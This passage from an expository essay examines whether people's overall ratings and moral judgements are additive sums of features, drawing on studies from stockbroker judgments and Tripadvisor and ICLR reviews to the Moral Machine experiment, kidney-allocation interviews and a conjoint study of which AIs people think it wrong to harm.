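Both a and r have a variance of 2. The terms 3a and 3r each contribute 9 × 2 = 18 to the variance of the value, and ar contributes 2 × 2 = 4. Even for someone who never adds, the best additive model explains 90 per cent (36/40) of the variance in their judgements.

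That model is 3 × accuracy + 3 × relevance − 9. It values each point of accuracy at 3 in every answer, but to this person a point is worth 1 when relevance is 1 and 5 when relevance is 5. The model also ranks some answers wrongly. It gives 9 to an answer that scores 5 for accuracy and 1 for relevance, and 6 to an answer that scores 2 and 3, but their true values are 5 and 6. Taking logarithms would remove the interaction by turning the product into a sum, but a researcher who fits a sum to the raw ratings will not learn this from the 90 per cent figure.

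The value of each ellipse in Dawes's table was xy + yz + xz, where x, y and z stood for size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term is a product, yet an equally weighted sum of x, y and z had a correlation of .97 with the value, so it explained 94 per cent of the variance.

Ratings of real things can make it even harder to tell whether value is a product or a sum of features, because the features tend to rise and fall together. A hotel with clean rooms, for example, usually has good service. In the extreme case, if value is accuracy times relevance and the two scores are always equal, value is the score squared. A straight line then explains 96 per cent of the variance. A sum with curved terms explains all of it, because adding half the square of each score gives the exact value. Telling a product from a sum therefore requires options that are good in one way and bad in another.

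### Stockbrokers and psychologists

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, avoided that problem by inventing the options. Two stockbrokers each rated 128 imaginary companies on a nine-point scale from "do not buy" to "buy". Eleven features with two levels each described a company, such as whether its dividend yield was high or low and whether its profit margins were rising or falling. Slovic chose the 128 combinations so that pairwise interactions could be separated from main effects. The size of the interactions depends heavily on how one counts:

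| Measure, counting statistically significant effects only | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects, share of variance | 72% | 80% |
| Interactions, share of variance | 7% | 5% |
| Interactions, share of the summed sizes of all effects | 27% | 19% |
| Interactions plus the main effects of the features involved, share of variance | 36% | 85% |

Variance squares every effect, so it makes small effects look negligible beside large ones. Slovic preferred the unsquared measure in the third row, partly because it matched the brokers' own views better. When the brokers were asked to divide 100 points among the features by importance, Broker A's answers came very close to this measure, though Broker B's were less accurate. The last row overstates interactions, because it counts a feature's whole main effect as interaction even if the feature interacts only slightly with another.

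The form of the interactions is more informative than any of these percentages. Broker A took a high dividend yield as a good sign when profit margins were falling and as a bad sign when they were rising. He explained that a growing company with good prospects usually keeps its money to invest. The rating scale cannot produce a reversal like this. Two other interactions were significant for both brokers and had almost the same form, even though the brokers' ratings correlated at only .32. This agreement makes the two interactions less likely to be due to chance, which would make about three of the 55 pairs of the eleven features look significant at a 5 per cent threshold.

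Slovic had earlier used the same method with Paul Hoffman and Leonard Rorer to study radiologists diagnosing stomach ulcers. They too found interactions in many cases, but a linear combination of the signs on the X-ray predicted most of the variation in the diagnoses.

Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, reanalyzed the judgments of the 29 psychologists in Dawes's first row. Each had rated all 861 patients on an 11-step scale of psychosis, using 11 test scores per patient. Ganzach added one term to the linear model, the spread of each patient's scores around their average. An equally weighted sum treats a patient with two moderate scores the same as one with a high score and a low score. On average, the psychologists judged the second patient to be more disturbed, which means they gave extra weight to the worst signs. The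 effect of spread was significant for 25 of the 29 and stronger among staff psychologists than among trainees, but the term added only .01 to the share of variance explained, which averaged .58.

So a departure from the linear rule that most of the psychologists shared was almost invisible in the overall fit. It may not be a departure from additivity, though. For standardised scores z₁ to z₁₁, the squared spread is

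(z₁² + … + z₁₁²) − (z₁ + … + z₁₁)² / 11.

The first part is a sum of curved terms, one per score, and only the second part contains products of different scores. The first part would matter to anyone who gives more weight to the step from a high score to a very high one than to the step from low to moderate, whatever the other scores are. Ganzach considers this explanation and rejects it as less parsimonious, but including a squared term for each score would have tested it directly.

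### Consumer choices

Marketing studies often judge a model by whether it predicts market shares. *Effect of Level of Disaggregation on Conjoint Cross Validations* (Krieger, Green and Umesh, 1998) describes a study by Elrod, Louviere and Davey (1992) in which students evaluated rented flats that differed in rent, number of bedrooms, distance from the university and safety. Elrod and colleagues fitted three models to the students' ratings and four to their choices. One model in each set included interactions. The ratings-based and choice-based models generally predicted similar market shares.

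Similar market shares are weak evidence that interactions are absent. A market share adds up many people's choices, so errors about individuals can cancel. Krieger and colleagues also point out that predictions depend little on the exact weights when people agree on what is better, and almost everyone prefers lower rent and a safer area. Including interactions can also add enough estimation error to cancel what the model gains from them.

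Krieger and colleagues then chose features on which tastes differ, asking 128 business students to evaluate sporty cars that varied in make, colour, price and three other features. A model with the same part-worths for everyone had an average correlation of .40 with answers not used to fit it. Models with separate part-worths for each student reached about .7. All of these models were additive, so the study did not test for interactions, but it shows that a single shared sum can predict answers much less well than individual sums, even if each person's values add up.

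### Averaging instead of adding

The psychologist Norman Anderson objected to this reliance on correlations, because a seriously wrong model can still correlate highly with the ratings. He proposed the *parallelism* test instead, in which people rate every combination of the levels of two features. The researcher plots the ratings against one feature, with a separate line for each level of the other. If the ratings add up, the lines are parallel, or equivalently, every interaction contrast is zero.

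People's ratings often passed this test, but averaging would also produce parallel lines. Anderson distinguished summing from averaging by varying how much information people received. In studies of personality impressions, adding mildly favourable adjectives to very favourable ones lowered the rating. If people were summing, the rating should have risen, because a favourable adjective should have a positive part-worth. Averaging can explain the drop, because the mild adjectives pull the average down.

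Birnbaum (1976) writes an averaging rule for two pieces of information which, leaving out a factor for how reliable each piece is, has the form

rating = (a·s₀ + b·s₁ + c·s₂) / (a + b + c).

Here s₀ is the impression a person starts with, s₁ and s₂ are the values of the two pieces of information, and a, b and c are weights. When there is only one piece, c is zero. Suppose the weights are otherwise all 1 and the starting impression is 3. Raising the value of a single piece from 1 to 5 then raises the rating from 2 to 4. If a second piece is present, the same change raises the rating by only 4/3, regardless of the second piece's value.

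For a fixed list of features, an average with fixed weights is additive because it is a sum divided by a constant. But the part-worths shrink as the list grows, so a researcher cannot carry them over from a study with four features to one with eight. An average also stops being additive if a feature's weight depends on its level. Suppose people ignore their starting impression and give a score of 1 three times the weight of a score of 5. Two 5s average 5, two 1s average 1, and a 5 with a 1 averages (5 + 3)/4 = 2. The first bad feature lowers the average by 3 and the second lowers it by only 1, so the lines are no longer parallel and the interaction contrast is 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 2.

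### How wrong a restricted model can be

The older studies usually compared a sum with one particular alternative. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) assume only that raising the score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating (*monotonicity*). They prove three results about how badly more restricted models can fail.

The first is about estimating the overall rating. The restricted models may convert each criterion's levels to any increasing set of numbers, add products of any combination of criteria, and rescale the total. Even with this flexibility, if there are two or more criteria with at least four levels each, some monotone rules differ from every such model by at least a fixed amount. Kitch and Shah say the resulting error is as bad as random guessing "up to a constant factor", but that factor is large. Their proof guarantees only that the average squared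 error is at least 1/18,432 on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.7 per cent of the scale.

The result on ranking applies to additive models, with or without rescaling. It starts from this table, in which 9 is best:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| **Level 2** | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| **Level 3** | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The table fails double cancellation because the options ranked 3, 8 and 6 beat those ranked 2, 7 and 4 respectively, even though the two groups use the same levels. Kitch and Shah repeat this pattern across a larger grid and prove that every additive model must misrank at least about 1 in 81 of all pairs, counting a tie as half an error.

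Both results are about rules built to be difficult, and they are not evidence that anyone evaluates things that way. The true errors for such rules may be larger than the minimum the proofs guarantee.

The third result is more worrying in practice, because it needs only an ordinary interaction and an uneven sample. Suppose an evaluator gives an item 1 point if it meets both of two equally important criteria and 0 otherwise. For every item that meets both, the data contain three that meet only the first and one that meets only the second. The best-fitting weighted sum without a constant then gives the first criterion a weight of 1/7 and the second a weight of 3/7. The second looks three times as important because fewer items in the data meet it and still score 0.

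Fitted weights can even rank criteria in the wrong order. Kitch and Shah give an example in which an item scores 1/4 if it meets only the first criterion, 0 if it meets only the second and 1 if it meets both. If the sample has no items that meet only the second, the fitted weights are 1/4 for the first criterion and 3/4 for the second. They warn that this problem could affect a 2023 study of proposed designs for a NASA robot, which compared how different groups of experts weighted novelty and feasibility. The groups' weights could differ even if the groups agreed on how to value the two criteria.

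### A model between linear and monotone

Kitch and Shah's remedy is an algorithm that can fit any monotone rule but prefers one close to a weighted sum. It chooses a monotone function f and a linear function g that minimise

average of (f(x) − y)² + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))².

The first average is over the reviews in the data, where x is a review's criterion scores and y is its overall rating. The second is over the different combinations of scores that occur. f has to be linear when λ is infinite and can be any monotone function when λ is zero. The algorithm fits f to three-quarters of the data with each of 20 values of λ, picks the value whose fit best predicts the remaining quarter, and refits f to all the data with that value.

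Kitch and Shah prove that when people's ratings really are linear, this method's worst-case error is at most a constant factor larger than that of linear regression. If every combination of scores can occur, the error also shrinks to zero for any monotone rule as the data grow, but the guaranteed rate is slow. With d criteria and N ratings, the bound on squared error falls roughly as N^(−1/d), so with six criteria, halving the bound takes about 64 times as many ratings.

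On simulated ratings with two criteria and five levels, the algorithm did about as well as linear regression when the ratings followed a linear rule. When they followed a rule that takes the lower of two weighted scores, linear regression had 1.2 times the algorithm's error after 50 ratings and more than 13 times after 1,000. More data helped the algorithm, but linear regression stopped improving at about 400 ratings.

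### Hotel ratings

Kitch and Shah then studied four sets of Tripadvisor reviews, keeping 20% of each for testing. Guests give a hotel an overall rating from 1 to 5 stars and may also rate its value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. *Prediction error* is the average squared difference between predicted and actual overall ratings. *Reducible error* is prediction error minus the lowest error that any monotone function could achieve on the test reviews.

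| Reviews | Prediction error, linear | Prediction error, new algorithm | Reducible error, linear | Reducible error, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All guests, 2019 (332,349) | 0.245 | 0.217 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Business (197,031) | 0.209 | 0.192 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Couples (302,894) | 0.176 | 0.161 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Families (371,185) | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.011 |

For the 2019 reviews, prediction error fell by 11.6 per cent and reducible error by 69 per cent. Both percentages describe the same improvement of 0.028. Most of the prediction error is disagreement between guests who gave identical scores on all six criteria, and no function of those scores can remove it. (The benchmark also fits some of the noise in the test reviews, which makes both reducible errors too large by the same amount. The 69 per cent is therefore, if anything, too low.)

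When Kitch and Shah held the other criteria at 3 stars and varied one, the overall rating rose steeply at the low end and then levelled off. Going from 1 to 2 stars mattered most for service, and going from 4 to 5 made almost no difference for any of the three criteria they plotted. This is good evidence that hotel ratings are not linear, but they could still be additive, because an additive model can give each star level its own part-worth and so produce exactly these curves.

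The appendix compares the algorithm with a neural network and a set of decision trees, both also limited to monotone functions. Their reducible errors for the 2019 reviews were 0.014 and 0.023. But these models can also represent interactions, so the comparison doesn't test whether interactions are needed. It leaves out an additive model with curved terms, which would need only 25 numbers for six criteria with five levels each. Kitch and Shah had over 260,000 reviews to fit it to. If it also reached an error of about 0.217, a sum would describe the hotel ratings as well as any model they tried.

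### Conference reviews

Peer review provides better evidence for an interaction. Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews of 19,494 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

In the fitted function, one more point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other criteria scored 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they scored 3 or 4. The algorithm selected λ = 0, the least linear option, and the fully linear model predicted held-out reviews worse than every other version. Contribution accounted for 47 per cent of the criteria's predictive power, more than soundness or presentation.

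Such an interaction may make little difference to prediction. Kitch and Shah say that their analysis of the 2025 reviews gave similar results, yet on those reviews their algorithm reduced prediction error only from 1.280 to 1.257, or 1.8 per cent. For 2023 and 2024 the reductions were 1.8 and 4.5 per cent. They judged none of these gains statistically significant and suspected that the samples were too small. However, they report standard errors separately for each method. Comparing the two methods' errors review by review would have been more sensitive, because both methods are predicting the same unpredictable reviewers.

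The algorithm also did not beat linear regression on 3,850 evaluations of the NASA robot designs, where both had an error of 0.893. The choice of a nearly linear function mostly reflects how few ratings there were. For the 89 evaluations by people with expertise in both robotics and aerospace, the algorithm chose a fully linear model.

Kitch and Shah also used 27,857 human reviews from ICLR 2024 to plot how the overall rating changed with one criterion while the others stayed at 2 or at 3. The human curves were nearly straight, which fits either a sum or a product of the criteria. If value is soundness times contribution, for example, each point of soundness adds 2 when contribution is fixed at 2, and adds 3 when contribution is fixed at 3. The slope would therefore change between the two plots under a product, but not under a sum.

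Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70b, also reviewed the same papers. GPT-4o's curves flattened out when the other criteria were at 2 and grew steeper when they were at 3. In an additive model the two curves would have the same shape and differ only in height, so GPT-4o's ratings do not add up on their original scale. However, GPT-4o used a narrow range of scores, which makes the shapes uncertain. It applied its criteria far more consistently than people did. The best monotone function left an error of 0.32 for GPT-4o, 1.14 for Llama and 1.25 for the human reviewers. GPT-4o's fitted function was also much closer than Llama's to the human one, with an average squared difference of 0.97 compared with 5.16.

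Much of the human figure comes from reviewers disagreeing about how to turn criteria into a verdict. Kitch and Shah estimated the effect of this disagreement by replacing every 2026 reviewer's overall rating with the rating the fitted function gives for that reviewer's criterion scores. This replacement would change 16 per cent of the conference's decisions if it simply accepted the 29 per cent of papers with the highest average ratings. Kitch and Shah acknowledge that some of the reviewers who departed from the function may have had good reasons that the three criteria do not cover.

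### Could a sum explain the reviews after all?

Curved terms alone cannot explain the difference between 0.4 and 1.2, because in any additive model a point has the same average effect for weak and strong papers.

Rescaling could fully explain this pattern. Suppose reviewers add their three scores, giving a total from 3 to 12, and the overall rating rises by 0.4 per point up to a total of 7 and by 1.2 per point from 8 upwards. If two of the scores add up to 3, raising the third from 1 to 4 moves the total from 4 to 7, and each point adds 0.4 to the rating. If the two add up to 7, the same increase moves the total from 8 to 11, and each point adds 1.2. Reviewers who simply add their scores would therefore produce the same pattern as the real ones.

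A bend like this is plausible because an overall rating is also a recommendation. A reviewer who is sure a paper should be rejected has little reason to distinguish a bad paper from a slightly less bad one, and no rating goes below 0. The interaction would then be removable. It would still matter to anyone who averages or adds the ratings, but it would not show that the reviewers' ranking of papers is non-additive.

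Kitch and Shah do not test this explanation, but a researcher could use their data to check mutual preferential independence, for example by testing whether reviewers trade soundness against contribution the same way when a paper is badly presented as when it is well presented. A researcher could also fit a rescaled additive model and check whether the unrestricted monotone function still predicts held-out reviews better. Three criteria at four levels give only 64 combinations, so tens of thousands of reviews should be enough for all but the combinations that reviewers rarely use.

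Kitch and Shah's algorithm and its rivals all assume that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating, so they cannot detect interactions in which it does. If polished writing helped a sound paper but counted against an unsound one, as friendliness did for inaccurate answers, the algorithm would estimate that presentation makes no difference to unsound papers. This monotonicity assumption is reasonable for criteria such as soundness or cleanliness, but it excludes the reversals that would be the clearest evidence that overall ratings are not a sum of the criteria.

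How the reviews were collected also limits what they can show. Each reviewer gives both the three criterion scores and the overall rating, so a halo effect may pull the criterion scores towards the reviewer's overall opinion of the paper. The ratings in different parts of the table also come from different reviewers. If reviewers who give high criterion scores also spread their overall ratings more widely, the pooled data will show steeper effects for strong papers even if each reviewer's ratings add up. Having every reviewer rate the same papers, with features varied or scored by someone else, would remove both problems.

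## What moral choices show

Moral philosophers often argue by describing two cases that differ in only one factor. If one case seems worse, they conclude that the factor matters in general, and if neither seems worse, they conclude that it doesn't. Kagan (1988) attacked this inference in *The additive fallacy* because a factor's effect can differ from one pair of cases to another.

### The additive fallacy

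The best-known target is James Rachels's 1975 argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002). Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

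Kagan objected that this only follows if a factor that matters at all makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. He traced that idea to the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors. A different pair of cases can point the other way. In one from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a rescuer hurrying to save five people either drives past a sixth who needs help or drives over someone trapped on the road. Most people think the second is far worse. Someone who rated the wrongness of all four acts from 0 to 10 might give these numbers:

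| | Lets someone die | Kills someone |
|---|---|---|
| **Rescuer on the way to save five others** | 1 | 8 |
| **Relative who wants the boy dead** | 10 | 10 |

Killing adds 7 points in the top row and nothing in the bottom row, so the interaction contrast is −7. No rescaling can remove it, because killing would need a part-worth that is both positive and zero. (This depends on Smith and Jones being exactly equal. If Smith is slightly worse but readers have run out of condemnation, the interaction could come from the scale.)

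Kagan also asked why factors should combine by addition rather than, say, multiplication, but Rachels's inference would still hold if the factors were positive numbers multiplied together. It requires only preferential independence, which such a product has because a factor that raises it in one case raises it in every case. The inference fails when one factor can remove another's effect. For example, the fact that an act is a killing may count heavily against it when the victim is a bystander, but not at all when the victim is a murderous attacker.

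### Organic unities and holism

In 1903, G. E. Moore warned against assuming additivity. He held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes *organic unities*. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives everyday examples. Tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish, and a knife and fork are much more useful together than either is alone.

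According to Jonathan Dancy's *holism about reasons*, values fail to add up because the same consideration can favour an act in one situation and be irrelevant or count against the act in another. The pleasure an act would give someone is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's pleasure makes torture worse.

Moore holds that a part keeps its own value wherever it occurs and that the whole has some extra value, positive or negative, while Dancy holds that the part's contribution itself changes from one whole to another. Both accounts fit the friendliness example, where v = 2a − f + 2af. On Moore's account, friendliness is always worth −1, and combining it with accuracy adds 2. On Dancy's, friendliness is worth −1 in an inaccurate answer and +1 in an accurate one. The totals are the same, so no experiment on people's choices can distinguish the accounts, but either would show up as an interaction.

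A defender of addition can reply that these factors are too coarse. If we split "pleasure" into "innocent pleasure" and "sadistic pleasure", each may have a fixed value. We could likewise split "killing" into "killing a bystander" and "killing an attacker".

This reply can always succeed, for the same reason that adding "accurate and friendly" to a list of features makes the friendliness example additive. But it gives up what made additivity useful. Rachels needed to change one factor and leave the rest alone, but changing "killing a bystander" to "killing an attacker" also changes the victim. Brown argues that additivity is significant only when a whole is divided into parts that, like the whole, can exist independently. The reply also gives up prediction, because a theory with a separate value for each of the 512 combinations of nine yes-or-no factors only lists verdicts.

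Verdicts on a few famous cases also can't show how common or how large such interactions are. Measuring that requires many people to judge many combinations.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected about 40 million such judgements through a website. In each dilemma, a driverless car's brakes had failed, and the visitor chose whether it should stay in its lane and kill one group or swerve and kill another.

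The researchers built the dilemmas from 20 types of character, including a girl, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog. Of the 13 dilemmas in a session, 12 contrasted the two groups in one of six ways (humans or pets, young or old, women or men, fit or large, high or low status, more or fewer lives), and one was completely random. The dilemmas also varied in whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, illegally or without a signal.

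Awad and colleagues summarised this conjoint study by average effects. A group was 49 percentage points more likely to be spared if it was the young group than if it was the old one. These dilemmas always set young against old, so people spared the young about three times in four. They preferred letting the car stay in its lane by only 6 points. These figures depend on the design. Awad and colleagues note that adding an equal number of dilemmas with two similar groups, such as men against men, would halve the effects of most character features.

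They looked for interactions by recalculating the effects separately for swerving and staying, for passengers and pedestrians, and for each state of the crossing signal. But these effects are differences in probability, which can change from one condition to another even when the values behind them add up. Some interactions were also impossible to study. Passengers can't cross a road illegally, so the table of passengers and pedestrians by legality has empty cells. A dilemma that varied two features at once, such as an old woman against a boy, could come up only in the one random dilemma per session.

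### An additive model against a neural network

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tested the sum more directly. They took the 15,226,477 choices between two groups of pedestrians and gave each group the value

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ.

Here lᵢ is the number of characters of type i in the group and uᵢ is the value of each one. In the second sum, which covers moral principles, fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to the group and λₘ is the principle's weight. At first the model had two principles, a penalty if sparing the group required the car to swerve and another if the group was crossing illegally. The Bradley–Terry rule then converted the difference between the two groups' values into the probability of each choice.

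As a benchmark they trained a neural network on the same information, with no restriction on how it combined the features. They fitted every model to about 80 per cent of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest:

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The two principles only | 63.0% |
| Sum over characters only | 71.9% |
| Characters and the two principles | 75.6% |
| The same, plus six contrasts between the groups | 76.0% |
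| Plus further contrasts | 76.4% |
| Plus two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| Plus three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The sum over characters and principles did almost as well as the network. Guessing would be right half the time, and the sum beat that by 25.6 points, compared with 26.8 for the network. The upper bound in the last row is probably too high, because it uses the same choices to find each majority and to score it, so it partly fits random variation in dilemmas that few people answered. The 3.6-point gap between this bound and the network is therefore not evidence of further interactions.

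To find out what the sum was missing, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where its predictions differed most from the network's. Comparing the sum with the raw data would have misled them. The largest gap there came from a dilemma in which 99.4 per cent of 649 answers were to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats, compared with 11 to 26 per cent in 44 similar dilemmas. Chance can't produce a difference that large among 649 independent answers, so it is more likely that the data were faulty, perhaps because one visitor answered repeatedly.

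The comparison with the network revealed real failures in the additive model. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier version of the analysis with a somewhat smaller set of choices, gives examples. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. The additive model predicted that 41 per cent of people would save the woman, but 78 per cent did, and the network predicted 80 per cent. In the additive model, the combined penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat.

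Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle that favours humans in choices between humans and animals, and similar principles for the other five contrasts in the original design. These additions closed a third of the accuracy gap between the sum and the network, and over half of the gap on a measure of the probability each model gave to the choices. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points because a simple sum already predicts most dilemmas correctly.

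The final model had moved far from adding up characters. A man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, while the principle favouring humans over animals has a weight of 1.034. The features overlap so much that no single weight is reliable, but most of the preference for humans clearly comes from the contrast between the groups rather than from individual characters.

An ordinary search for interactions did not reveal this. Agrawal and colleagues also started from the characters and the two principles, added all their two-way and three-way interactions (more than 11,000 of them three-way), and discarded those that were not significant. The resulting model was only slightly better than the plain sum and worse than adding the six contrasts. Expressing an idea as simple as "humans against animals" through counts of 20 character types would take an interaction among at least 20 features.

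Two things make it hard to say what these contrasts reveal about anyone's values. They describe a pair of groups, so a group's value in the model depends on who is on the other side. In that case there may be no fixed score for each group to break down. (A penalty for any group made up entirely of animals would give similar predictions for many dilemmas, and would restore a score for each group, though not an additive one.)

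The other difficulty is that every model in the table gives all visitors the same values, but pooled choices can show an interaction that no individual has. That would happen if half the visitors always saved humans over animals and the other half mostly followed the crossing signal.

### Three effects in new experiments

Agrawal and colleagues then tested three of the patterns in preregistered experiments with 2,086 people recruited online. Only one of the three gives strong evidence of an interaction.

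People chose between saving a dog and saving either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal at rates 11 to 28 per cent lower than the others, and all 18 comparisons were significant. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanisation, meaning that people do not give criminals the special protection over animals that they give other humans. That would be an interaction, but the experiment never set a criminal against another human, so a low part-worth for criminals would explain the results just as well. The evidence for the interaction comes from the model of the original data, which needed a separate term for criminals against animals.

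In some dilemmas, people chose between saving a child and saving an old person. Other dilemmas added an adult to each side. If values add up, the two adults cancel and the choice should stay the same. But when the child's side was crossing illegally, people were less willing to save it if it included an adult. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people hold adults, but not children, responsible for breaking the law. They predicted a difference in four comparisons and found a significant one in three. They predicted no difference in the eight comparisons where the child's side was crossing legally or had no signal, and seven of those showed no significant difference.

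This is close to a direct test of preferential independence, and differences between people can't explain the result. If every person had values that added up and chose by the Bradley–Terry rule, adding the same adult to both sides would leave each person's probabilities unchanged, so the average wouldn't change either. Counting each person who crosses illegally for less doesn't seem to explain the result either. If people did that, the extra adults should have helped the child's side when the old person's side was breaking the law, but in most comparisons they made no significant difference.

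*The benefit of the doubt.* The last experiment asked people to choose between men and women, and between large people and athletes. They tended to favour women and athletes. Without a crossing signal, people saved a woman or an athlete in the car's path at a rate about halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing, but saved a man or a large person at a rate close to the one for illegal crossing. All eight comparisons came out as predicted.

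Measured in probabilities, this is an interaction between the signal, the person and the car's direction, but part of it may come from using probabilities instead of log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of saving a large man in the car's path are 0 if he is crossing legally, −1 if there is no signal and −2 if he is crossing illegally. These log-odds are evenly spaced, but the probabilities are 50, 27 and 12 per cent, and 27 is below the halfway point of 31. A model that is additive in log-odds would therefore predict some shortfall from the halfway point for anyone whom people seldom save, though probably less than Agrawal and colleagues observed.

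### When people would rather not choose

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected that the Moral Machine forced people to discriminate. They asked about each feature separately and added the option of equal treatment. For example, people could say that self-driving cars should kill children to save the elderly, kill the elderly to save children, or treat their lives equally. About 80 per cent chose equal treatment on that question, and it was also the most common answer to every other question except the one about saving more or fewer lives.

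Awad and colleagues answered in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the wording favoured equality, because only the first two options contained the word "kill". When Bigman and Gray used a less favourable wording, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points in half the questions. Awad and colleagues add that visitors who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided by another feature. If most had done so, age would have had no average effect.

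After finishing the dilemmas, 585,531 visitors also set a slider for each of the nine features, with equal treatment at the midpoint. These visitors still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For the four features with weak effects in the dilemmas, the most common setting was equal treatment. The results differed only for social status. People favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but indicated on the sliders that status should not count. The sliders are not independent evidence, because each started at a position estimated from the visitor's choices. However, the pattern was the same among people who had moved the relevant slider.

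The result for status is a problem for any model fitted to choices, additive or not. A model may correctly predict that people will favour an executive over a homeless person, and so reproduce a bias that the same people reject when asked about it. But an additive model can still represent a preference for equal treatment, because status would simply have a part-worth of zero at every level.

### Who should get the kidney

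People's choices alone don't show how they decided. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Participants first discussed which features should count, then chose between the patients in each of three pairs and explained their choices. The patients differed in expected years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious crimes committed.

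Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models, which earlier work on kidney allocation had often used, are hard to justify for moral decisions. That is right about linear models, but some of these rules are still additive:

| Rule a participant described | Can a sum represent it? |
|---|---|
| Dependents count as "none" or "some", not by number | Yes, with the same part-worth for any number above zero |
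| Time on the waiting list matters once it reaches about five years | Yes, with part-worths that rise only from there |
| Dependents matter only if the patient is young | No, this is an interaction |
| A small difference between the patients doesn't count | No, and there may be no score for each patient at all |

The last rule causes the most trouble. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and consider three patients:

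- Ana would gain 10 years and has two dependents.
- Ben would gain 14 years and has one.
- Cara would gain 18 years and has none.

Ana beats Ben and Ben beats Cara on dependents, but Cara beats Ana because a difference of eight years does not count as close. These preferences form a cycle, so no value function can represent them, whether it adds the features or combines them in some other way.

Other participants gave each patient points for their advantages. This is a sum if the points depend only on the patient's own features. But a participant who gives a point for each feature on which one patient does better than the other can also choose in a circle, picking patient A over B, B over C, and C over A.

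When Keswani and colleagues described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighing the features and adding them up was closest to how they decided, though they couldn't give exact weights. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about something during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements.

Interviews like these can show that a rule exists but not how common it is, and people's explanations may not match how they choose. People in an earlier study had often changed their answers on two of the three pairs, and hard cases may encourage shortcuts that people don't need in easy ones. As the studies of clinicians and stockbrokers showed, a weighted sum can predict the choices of someone who follows quite different rules. The interviews are most useful for suggesting which interactions a larger study should test, such as the one between a patient's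 age and dependents.

### Which AIs it seems wrong to harm

A conjoint study of 1,163 people in the United States examined a different moral judgement. Each person saw 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings and chose which one in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions varied 11 features, but each person saw only seven of them.

All 11 features affected the choices. An AI that acted on moral judgements "to a great extent" was 24 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that did not at all. Expressing emotions added 22 points, recognising emotions and cooperating with humans each added about 18, and having a human-like body rather than no body added 16. Autonomy, language and the complexity of the AI's program had smaller effects, of 9 to 11 points.

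These are average effects, and the article reports no tests of interactions between the features. It mentions testing whether effects differed between groups of participants, such as by political views, but they could differ even if everyone's values were additive.

The omission matters for the researchers' interpretation. They suggest that people see AIs as threatening and may grant the highest levels of moral consideration only to AIs that show good intentions. That would be an interaction, because other features would count fully only when an AI showed good intentions. Average effects can't support this claim, since they would look the same if cooperation added a fixed amount to the moral consideration every AI receives.

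The data could test whether the features' effects add up. Any two features appeared together in about 11,500 of the 30,238 descriptions. If each had three levels, both would be at an extreme level in about 5,100 of those. The standard error of the interaction contrast would be roughly 3 percentage points, ignoring similarities among each person's answers, so the study had a good chance of detecting a contrast of 8 points. The test might show, for example, that autonomy makes people more protective of a cooperative AI and less protective of an uncooperative one.

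### Taboo trade-offs

Every weighted sum implies an exchange rate. If a policy's value falls by 5 for each extra death and rises by 1 for each €100 cut from a tax, then a cut of €500 makes up for one death. Many people refuse to set any such rate between lives and money. Psychologists call this kind of exchange a *taboo trade-off*.

An additive model can fit the choices of someone who refuses to trade one feature for another. Suppose someone always prefers the policy with fewer deaths and looks at taxes only to break ties. If taxes can differ by at most €1,000, a sum that counts each death as €1,001 in taxes ranks every policy exactly as this person does. The €1,001 is not an amount they would accept in exchange for a death, since it would have to rise if the study offered larger tax cuts.

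Other people object to the exchange itself. They might value four policies like this:

| | No tax cut | Tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| **No extra deaths** | 0 | 1 |
| **Extra deaths** | −5 | −7 |

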